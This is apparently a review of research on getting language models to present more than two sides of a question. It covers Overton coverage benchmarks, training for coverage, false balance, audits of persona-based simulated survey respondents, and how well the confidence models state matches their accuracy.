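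Prompting in different languages is another way to get different opinions from one model. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, translated questions about disputed social norms into Chinese and Japanese, told the model it was an assistant who spoke the language, and translated the replies back into English. With GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models, the combined replies were more varied than those from personas, a higher temperature or a request to be as diverse as possible. Translation alone did not increase variety in preliminary tests. The researchers scored the replies by entropy, which measures only how spread out they are, so a high score does not mean they match the opinions of Chinese, Japanese or English speakers.

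### Overton pluralism

Most people read one reply, so it matters whether that reply covers all the reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues call this coverage Overton pluralism, after the Overton window in politics, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.

Post-training might improve this kind of coverage even while it makes repeated replies more alike. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, a 2024 paper, found that post-trained models wrote longer answers that combined information from several of the base model's replies. Some of the variety that seems to be lost between replies may therefore be present within each one.

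In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the range of viewpoints a single reply covers. They recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions on politics, family, religion and other subjects. For each of three questions, each participant wrote their own view, rated how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as holding a distinct viewpoint.

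A reply covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for representing them. If $W(x)$ is the set of viewpoints on question $x$, then the coverage of model $M$ is

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(M,x)=\frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y\in W(x)}\mathbf 1\{y\in M(x)\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the reply covers viewpoint $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. The average over all questions is the model's OvertonScore.

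The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. Another 5% or so accepted some regulation but also affirmed the right to bear arms, a position that a two-sided framing would miss. OpenAI's o4-mini covered these two of the six viewpoints, for a score of 0.33. The other seven models covered none, so even the majority did not feel well represented by their replies.

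Because the basic score counts a rare view as much as a common one, the researchers also calculated a version that weights each view by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, o4-mini scored 0.66 by this measure. The table gives the results for all 60 questions.

| | Every viewpoint counts equally | Weighted by number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| A reply covering only one viewpoint (the largest, when weighted) | 0.169 | 0.524 |
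| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3, the best model | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| All viewpoints covered by at least one model | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The models covered more than one viewpoint on a typical question, but often missed the most popular one. Only DeepSeek V3 had a higher weighted score than a reply that satisfied just the largest group. All eight replies together would cover considerably more viewpoints, but would still leave out almost a third.

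The equal-weight score can depend on very few people. The 1,208 participants answered three questions each, so each question had about 60 people. On the death penalty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of nine viewpoints and scored 0.22, but only 3.3% of that question's participants, or about two people, held those viewpoints. The weighted score is less sensitive to such small groups.

Coverage also differs from political neutrality. A bland reply may seem neutral because it leaves out every view that would annoy someone. On the 15 political questions, o4-mini covered the most viewpoints, although an earlier study ranked it the second most slanted model. Among the seven models in both studies, those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, but seven are too few to establish a general trade-off.

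These scores cover eight models from 2024 and 2025 and don't show how much a better prompt could raise them. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that when a user revealed their own belief, models covered fewer of the opinions that people had expressed in real discussions. A user who explains their position before asking for other perspectives may therefore get fewer perspectives.

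### Training for coverage

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) compares prompting with training. Explicitly asking small models for several perspectives raised their scores from 16.6 to 27.2 out of 100 for Qwen2.5 3B and from 21.0 to 27.3 for Qwen3 8B. The score estimates how strongly a reply supports each perspective on a reference list.

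This result can be consistent with Yao's finding that an instruction to consider diverse perspectives does almost nothing, because the two studies measured different things. Yao measured how far apart the opinions were across 20 replies, while Fu's team measured how much of a list each reply covered. A model could add the same three missing views to every reply, which would make each one more complete without making the replies differ more from one another. Fu's team also used different models and a different request, which could also affect the size of the effect.

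The training is a form of reinforcement learning similar to the one Arabi and colleagues used. The model writes several replies to the same question, each consisting of a list of perspectives and a summary, and software scores them. The reward is

$$R=1.5\,r_{\text{cov}}+0.3\,r_{\text{uniq}}+R_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of reference perspectives that the reply matches, $r_{\text{uniq}}$ is the share of its own perspectives that are distinct, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ gives up to 0.2 for the correct format. Each perspective in the reply can match only one on the list, which stops a broad statement from counting several times.

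The uniqueness reward was necessary. Without it, the replies kept getting longer during training, because a model can increase its chance of a match by writing more. But giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage lowered the score on questions with five reference perspectives from 54.6 to 43.7. A reward for being different, like the request for varied essays, can move a model away from what people think.

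The table compares the trained Qwen3 8B with the same model and GPT-5.4, both of which received an explicit request for several perspectives.

| Model | Score on the team's own test | OvertonScore estimated by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped the small model on both tests. Its lead over GPT-5.4 on the team's own test is less impressive, because that test's questions and reference perspectives come from the same dataset as the training examples. A model generated those perspectives and people reviewed them. On the independent benchmark, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead without special training.

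That lead of 0.013 is too small to mean much. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the scores in place of human participants, and such estimates can be wrong by more than this. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings on political questions, the resulting ranking of models usually agreed well with the human one. But the predicted ratings gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.329, compared with 0.226 from human ratings. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models analysing debates overestimate the number of viewpoints and misread concessions, in which a writer grants a point to the other side. An automated judge with these faults could credit a reply with views it doesn't present.

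### Covering a view and showing how common it is

A reply can include every reasonable view and still give a false impression of public opinion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current rules. A reply that gives each position one paragraph covers every view, but a reader could easily conclude that the three groups are the same size.

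Weighting the OvertonScore does not solve this problem, because the weighted score measures how many people find their own view in the reply, not whether the reply includes how many others share it. If the car-free reply satisfied all three groups, it would score 1 on both the weighted and unweighted versions without giving any percentages. Yao's experiment has the same limitation, because 20 personas chosen for variety can bring up a view held by one person in a hundred as readily as one held by half the population.

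Someone who wants both the arguments and their popularity therefore has to ask for both. Current models can give percentages as a verbalised distribution, but only about as accurately as a very small poll. A real poll, where one exists, is a better source for the numbers, though the model can still help explain the reasons behind each answer.

### The problem of false balance

The main objection to asking for several perspectives is that it invites false balance on questions with only one good answer. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces the problem to the journalistic habit of presenting both sides, which is fair when people disagree about values or interpretations, but not when one side is wrong about a fact, such as where Barack Obama was born. A correction may not be enough to prevent the harm, because a false claim can influence an audience even when it has been fact-checked.

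Wu and Bodhwani's answer is to test for validity as well as coverage. Let $O_H$ be the set of views that people support or consider defensible, and $O_M$ the set that the model presents. Then

$$\mathrm{Coverage}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|},\qquad \mathrm{Validity}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Suppose a user asks whether astronauts landed on the Moon, and the only defensible answer is yes. A reply that presents both "yes" and "the landings were staged" as serious positions has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5, so measuring coverage alone would not reveal the mistake.

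In the essays that Kim's team collected, a typical model recovered about half of the human arguments (its coverage), and roughly half of its own arguments matched a human one (its validity). The true validity is probably higher, because there were so few human writers. The OvertonScore measures only coverage, and so does the largest part of the reward that Fu's team used. Their training does not penalize a model for a distinct perspective that matches nothing on the reference list, so developers who use such a reward would need a separate check for unsupported views.

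Validity depends on who decides which views are defensible. If the test is whether many people support a view, a popular falsehood will pass. Sorensen's definition of a reasonable answer allows this, because wide support is enough even without good evidence. Answers to factual questions have to be judged on evidence, however popular they are. Many questions involve disagreement about both facts and values. Whether human activity is warming the climate is a factual question, but how much people should pay to limit the warming also depends on values. A good reply would give one answer to the factual part and several to the rest.

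Some evidence suggests that models do not easily slip into false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three models answered users who were sceptical of established science. None of them became more willing to present the other side as equally credible, and a Llama model used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. But the experiment varied the user's scepticism and did not include requests for several perspectives. A direct request for other viewpoints puts more pressure on a model to find some, and could have a different effect.

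Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a reply could state how much support or certainty each answer has. This would let a model mention a fringe view without making it look respectable. The reply would need separate figures for support and certainty, because many people can believe a claim that is probably false.

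## Audits of personas against the groups they stand for

To find out whether a persona answers like the people it represents, researchers can audit it by putting the same questions to both.

### From short backstories to two-hour interviews

The case for personas began with simulated survey samples. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 short backstories based on real American survey respondents and compared its answers with theirs. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe two of the checks, which found that GPT-3 used similar political words about as often as people did and that human raters failed to tell its texts from people's. Both checks test whether an answer is plausible, but a text can sound as if a Republican wrote it and still express a view that few Republicans hold.

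The strongest later version replaces the backstory with a long interview. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, on subjects from their life story to experiences of arrest. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, to measure how consistent their own responses were.

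The original analysis used GPT-4o. Its best-known result was that agents built from the interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. A revision from late 2026 uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares several kinds of information about each person. That information never included the answer the model had to predict.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
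|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A short description the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic personas did barely better than giving everyone the most popular answer. The 85% figure should also be judged against that baseline, which scores 75% on the same relative scale (59.3 divided by 79.5) without using any information about the individual. The interview raises this to 87%, and adding the survey answers raises it to 92%.

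Some of the gain comes from finding answers that people had more or less given already in their interviews. Participants had stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and said enough to infer it for about four in ten, even after the researchers removed questions that duplicated the interview. Much of the gain remained when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, with accuracy still at 67.1%.

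The interviews did not help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for demographic personas, 0.29 for agents with the interview and survey answers, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The agents chose too much like somebody who only wants to maximise earnings. People's accounts of themselves may not reveal how they will treat a stranger when money is at stake.

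Three of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, though the data collection and first analyses came before the company. The comparison with simple baselines makes the results easier to trust because it shows how little the most basic personas add.

### Too uniform and too divided

A model can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the population. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile would answer yes to a question. The most accurate prediction for each of them is yes, which is right 60% of the time but makes the group appear unanimous.

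Park and colleagues therefore also compared the simulated population with the real one:

| | Demographic profile | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers (standard deviation, people = 1) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average distance from people's distribution, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
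| Variation that a single dimension accounts for | 43% | 24% | 14% |

The demographic personas varied too little, and their variation followed ideology too closely. Real people hold mixtures of views that don't fit one political camp. Many of these mixtures disappeared in the simulated population, which resembles binary framing across a whole society. The richer information closed roughly half of each gap.

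*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents in a Pew Research Center test also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A companion piece, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), concludes that digital twins, which are models of particular people, estimate public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

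Digital twins also do poorly at representing specific individuals. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found an average correlation of only 0.20 between twins' answers and those of the people they modelled. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information. Park and colleagues found the same problem with demographic personas, which agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Personas based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time.

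### How much a demographic persona could explain

People who share a demographic profile disagree, so even a perfect model could use that profile to predict their answers only to a limited extent. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this limit on existing collections of subjective judgments about texts. Persona variables explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers. A 70-billion-parameter model with persona prompts came fairly close to the limit, capturing 81% of what a regression trained on the real answers could explain.

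The consequence for a range of views follows from a standard identity. If $Y$ is a person's answer and $X$ the profile, the total variance splits into differences between profiles and differences among people with the same profile:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

Suppose differences between the groups that the personas represent account for 10% of the variance in human answers, and a model gives every persona exactly its group's average answer. The standard deviation of the simulated answers is then $\sqrt{0.10}$, or about 0.32, times that of the human answers. To produce more spread, the model must either vary its answers for the same persona or overstate the differences between personas. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely varied its answers for the same persona. The inflated correlation with ideology in Park's results suggests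 that demographic personas get much of their spread by overstating differences.

The 10% figure comes from judgments about texts, and a profile that includes party membership will explain more about how somebody votes. Still, Park and colleagues found a similar limit on a broad social survey. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on other participants' answers to the questions it had to predict, and with demographic profiles it reached only 62.2% accuracy. With interviews and survey answers, the same training reached 75.2%.

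### Answers that resemble an outsider's imitation

Auditors can compare a persona's answers with those of people in the group it represents and those of outsiders who try to answer as a member would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) used both groups in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 participants to cover 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. In mid-2023 they told four models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna 7B, to speak from the perspective of each identity. They then used six measures to test whether the models' free-text answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

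Wang and colleagues call it misportrayal when the model's answers are closer to the outsiders' imitations. For example, one persona with impaired vision began its view on immigration by saying that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". Someone with impaired vision would have little reason to mention this when discussing border policy, but an outsider who has only the label might.

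The problem varied by group and by question. When asked what it is like to have the identity, the models gave answers for a White person that were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons (four models and six measures). The count was 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On political questions, the count was highest for non-binary people, at 32 of 48 comparisons, and was 15 for White people. The effect did not appear when people and models judged whether a message was toxic, a task on which identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

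Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text rarely states who wrote it. The words "a blind person" often come from someone else writing about blind people, so the label leads the model to write like that. Authors do sign their texts, so the team tested this idea by replacing "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre". For Black men and women, using names often moved the answers closer to those of group members, though not all the way and not in every model. Names for White men and women helped less consistently.

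The other failure is flattening, in which a model portrays a group as less varied than it is. Nearly every model and identity showed it on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of them in 100 replies. The models' replies about being non-binary often included complaints that people ignore their pronouns, whereas one human participant described using both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 produced nonsense before its replies became as varied as people's.

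Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to a training objective that rewards the more likely text, but this explanation is incomplete. If a sentence continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30%, a model scores best by giving the two continuations those probabilities, not by putting all the probability on the first. All four models were trained further after learning to predict text, and the survey experiments suggest that this later training causes much of the flattening. If so, flattening may be easier to repair than the paper suggests.

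These models are no longer current. Park's 2026 results show compressed answers from a current model, so flattening persists, but the results don't measure whether that model's free-text answers still resemble outsiders' imitations.

### Changing the wording of the persona

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tests nine types of persona prompt on five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, with 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. Comparing the prompt types makes it possible to separate the effect of an identity from the effect of how the prompt expresses it. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, and for eight of the groups they also answered 100 Pew questions.

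To detect stereotypes, the team counted marked words, which appear significantly more often in descriptions of one group than in those of a reference group of White or male personas. Descriptions of Black personas often mentioned "resilience", and those of Middle Eastern personas often mentioned "faith". Non-binary personas had the most marked words and the least variety of any gender. Among the racial and ethnic groups, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas fared worst.

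The wording of the prompt strongly affected the self-descriptions. When told to think of a Hispanic person, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, although every prompt was in English. It wrote none in another language when the prompt used a surname such as "Ms. Garcia" or gave the identity in an interview format. Across all five models, names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words.

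But this part of the study has no human self-descriptions for comparison. The researchers assume that descriptions shouldn't differ by race or gender alone, so descriptions that ignored a persona's identity completely would score very well. Names also have associations beyond race and gender. Some models took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and one introduced "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris.

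The survey questions do allow a comparison with people, and the prompt wording mattered much less in that comparison. For the best model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, the average Wasserstein distance from real opinion was about 0.14 with direct prompts and 0.12 when the interview format stated the identity explicitly. With names, it was about 0.14 in every format. So making a persona sound less stereotyped does not necessarily make its opinions more accurate.

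The ranking of groups also changed, with White personas the furthest from real opinion and Black personas the closest. Because the survey data do not identify non-binary or Middle Eastern people, the comparison could not include personas from those groups.

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse on the survey than random answers, which had a distance of 0.25. This is weaker evidence of poor knowledge than it seems, because the team read the answers from next-token probabilities, and Llama put more than 99.9% on a single option in 88% of cases. Llama was good at picking the majority's answer, so much of its error came from giving too little probability to the minority's answers.

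### Details that the model makes up

Another way to get more varied personas is to have a model invent their biographies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what this does to opinions. They generated about a million personas with six open models, at four levels of invention:

1. Age, sex, race and state come from census data, with no contribution from the model.
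2. The model adds facts such as income, education and occupation, chosen from fixed lists.
3. The model adds subjective traits, such as party and leisure interests, in its own words.
4. The model writes a free description.

The personas then voted in simulated presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the biographies and cast the votes, the census-only personas came closest to the real 2024 result. As the model invented more of the personas' details, the vote moved further left, until the Democrats won every state. The vote also moved left in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, even though their results were probably in the training data.

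A likely reason is that the invented profile can determine the simulated vote. If a model writes "Democrat" into too many biographies, a faithful simulation of those biographies will give the Democrats too many votes. Adding more personas would not help, because they would come from the same skewed source. Most models leaned left, but Yi-34B leaned strongly to the right.

The drift extended beyond elections. Personas with more invented detail were more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheap one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so the results show that the added detail changed the personas' tastes, but they don't show which version was right. The biographies also became more cheerful as they got longer. They often mentioned pride, family and community,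 and seldom mentioned hardship.

Yao found that longer persona descriptions add little variety, and Li found that they can also add error. Longer descriptions clearly helped in Park's study, but their details came from the person each persona represented. A few true details were not enough, since short self-written descriptions did no better than demographics.

### Matching the personas to a population

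If a set of personas contains too many students or too few rural voters, a natural fix is to match it to the population. This requires knowing how traits occur together. Sampling from separate totals for income and health insurance, for example, could produce a persona who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford insurance. Li avoided this problem in the census-only personas by sampling age, sex, race and state jointly.

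Matching corrects only one of two possible errors. Let $w_g$ be the share of the population in group $g$ and $p_g$ the share of that group who support a proposal. Total support is

$$P=\sum_g w_g\,p_g$$

Matched personas have the right $w_g$, but misportrayal and flattening are errors in $p_g$. Suppose two equally large groups support a proposal at rates of 70% and 40%, so total support is 55%. If a model's personas all say yes in the first group and all say no in the second, its total is 50%. That is only 5 points too low, but the model has removed all disagreement within each group and widened the gap between them from 30 points to 100.

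This may be why matched personas did not close the gap in the experiments by Jang's and Russo's teams.

An accurate total can also reflect how well the model's training data covers a question. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that a digital-twin system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating, which pollsters ask about constantly. On newer or less prominent questions it was up to 12.8 points off, and newer models and more data did not help. They write for Verasight, which surveys real people and so has a commercial interest in the result, but the pattern fits the audits by researchers without that interest.

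### Rules for trusting simulated respondents

Many researchers validate a simulation by showing that it resembles human answers in one study, then rely on it in another where they have no human answers. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and argue that it can't support firm conclusions. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models' answers also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence that people show the effect.

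Hullman and colleagues say that a researcher must meet two conditions to substitute simulated answers for human ones. The first is that the model's training data did not include the study's questions, because otherwise success on those questions may not carry over to new ones. This is hard to establish for commercial models, whose developers seldom disclose the data.

The second is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity under study. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If a model overestimates Democrats' charitable donations by $5 and underestimates Republicans' by $5, its average error is zero when the groups are equally large, but its estimate of the difference between the parties is off by $10. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues describe, labels that were 90% accurate led to an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. To confirm that the errors are harmless, a researcher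 would have to collect the human answers that the model's answers were supposed to replace.

They therefore recommend statistical calibration, which keeps some human respondents and uses them to correct the model. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the estimate of a population average is

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y-\lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{surveyed}}-\bar f_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average answer of the people surveyed, $\bar f_{\text{surveyed}}$ is the model's average prediction for those same people, and $\bar f_{\text{other}}$ is its average prediction for a much larger set of profiles from the same population. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count.

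Suppose 54% of 200 respondents support a proposal. The model predicts 66% for them and 64% for 10,000 other profiles. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is 54 − (66 − 64), or 52%. The model is 12 points too high on the respondents, but the same bias enters both predictions and cancels. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that the respondents were slightly more supportive than the population. If the predictions are useless, $\lambda$ can be set to zero, which leaves the ordinary survey result.

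This method is sound, but so far it has saved few interviews. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the same precision as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another team, starting from 100 human responses, gained up to 14%.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a similar requirement that researchers calibrate a model's estimates and show that they are equivalent to human results before using them. The proposal covers group averages and the differences between them but expressly excludes the distribution of individual responses, so passing its tests would not show that a model represents a range of views.

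### Uses that survive the criticism

Simulated respondents remain useful for preparing research with people. They can reveal a confusing question or help researchers choose among many possible experiments. In Park's five experiments, the effects among the richest agents were typically 4.9 times too large, but they correlated at 0.92 with the real effects. Larger simulated effects therefore tended to match larger real ones, though five experiments is a small number. The simulated sizes themselves would be dangerous to use, because the sample an experiment needs shrinks with the square of the expected effect. A researcher who expected an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

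Interview-based agents also make sense when researchers expect to ask many later questions about subjects the interviews covered. Each participant in Park's study received $60, which is expensive for one survey but perhaps not for a hundred. Researchers would still need real participants to predict behaviour with money at stake.

Wang and colleagues regard widening the range of answers as one of the more defensible uses of personas, because the persona doesn't have to speak for a real group. They compared demographic labels with other prompts on three brainstorming tasks, such as listing the possible harms of an app for renting personalities. In every model, prompts that didn't mention race, gender, age or disability gave at least as many distinct answers as the demographic labels did. Random personas with hobbies and pets usually did best, and star signs also worked well in one model. Someone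 who wants more than two sides of a question can therefore ask a model to answer as people with different jobs, interests or political views, and treat the replies as positions to consider.

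## Tests of stated confidence on questions with right answers

The other common proposal for countering binary framing is to ask a model how sure it is. Researchers have mostly tested this verbalised confidence on factual questions, because anyone with the answer key can check it.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trace the method to Lin, Hilton and Evans's *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022). In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues studied models trained on human preferences. According to Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, they found that the confidence such a model writes out can be better calibrated than the probabilities it assigns to its answers, but that simply asking for it still produces overconfidence.

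### Two scores for a stated probability

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. A researcher puts answers with similar confidence into the same bin, such as 80–90%, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

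Here $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$. The result depends somewhat on how many bins the researcher chooses.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right and states 95% confidence every time. Each right answer adds $(0.95-1)^2=0.0025$ and each wrong one adds $0.95^2=0.9025$, so the Brier score is $(7\times0.0025+3\times0.9025)/10$, or 0.27. If it had stated 70% every time, it would have scored 0.21 with the same answers.

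No other constant figure would do better than 70%. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $c$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $c=p$, so a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. For this reason, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure. The table adds a third set of confidence statements for the same ten answers.

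| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 |
| 95% on the seven right answers, 5% on the three wrong ones | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The constant 70% has a perfect ECE and the last row has a slightly worse one, but only from the last row can a user see which answers to reject. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness of ECE and also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 if every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

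### Too confident on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1, answered six sets of questions. On average, they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

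The overall nine-point excess combines opposite errors on different tests. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%, and when judging answers supplied by someone else, about half of which were deliberately false. On science trivia and reading questions from a college admission test, every model except the smallest Llama was underconfident. The size of the excess therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a benchmark made only of the easier sets would have shown that most of these models were underconfident.

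Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does between hard and easy questions. A model that states 80% confidence on every question will be 30 points too high on questions it gets right half the time, and 15 points too low on questions it gets right 95% of the time. A user can't fix this by subtracting nine points from every stated confidence, because the right correction depends on how hard the question is for the model.

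The question sets differed in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. The model reads a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers can compare it directly with the model's. The task ranges from easy, such as guessing within 20 years for an 80-year-old, to nearly impossible, such as guessing within 1 year for a young adult.

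With the 1-year margin, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average when the real probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% when the real probability was 92.0%. Most of the error came from chat models, meaning those that their developers do not market as reasoning models.

| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
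| Average probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated and actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The reasoning and chat models guessed about equally well, so the reasoning models' advantage was almost entirely in how closely their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Claude Haiku 3 was the most extreme of the chat models. Its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty, which means its stated confidence hardly changed with the margin. In DeepSeek-R1, difficulty had almost no effect on overconfidence.

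The cause of the advantage is less clear. The prompt told every model to reason step by step, so this instruction alone was not enough to produce it. The reasoning models also tended to be larger, so size may have contributed. Some models may have seen the life tables in training, since the tables are public, although knowing them should have helped with both the guess and the confidence.

The researchers' data cleaning also matters for the other question sets. They kept only questions that all eleven models had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" instead of giving a number.

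### Fifteen newer models on 200 private questions

Public question sets may appear in a model's training data, which can raise both accuracy and confidence. For their benchmark, ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 200 new multiple-choice questions and kept them private. A quarter of the questions are about how objects move, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are long calculations, and others require exact words from well-known books. The rest should be unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

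Fifteen models answered every question three times. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

| | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.117 |
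| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.367 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, a title they give to Claude Opus 4.6. But the two models' Brier scores are the same to three decimal places, so this ranking has little behind it. The score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same score with fewer right answers, so its stated probabilities must have made up the difference.

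The volunteer shows this more clearly. Someone with 70.5% accuracy who stated 70.5% confidence every time would score 0.208, and the volunteer scored half that. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gives 0.143, and the model scored 0.103. So the volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's did, though a single volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, can't represent people in general.

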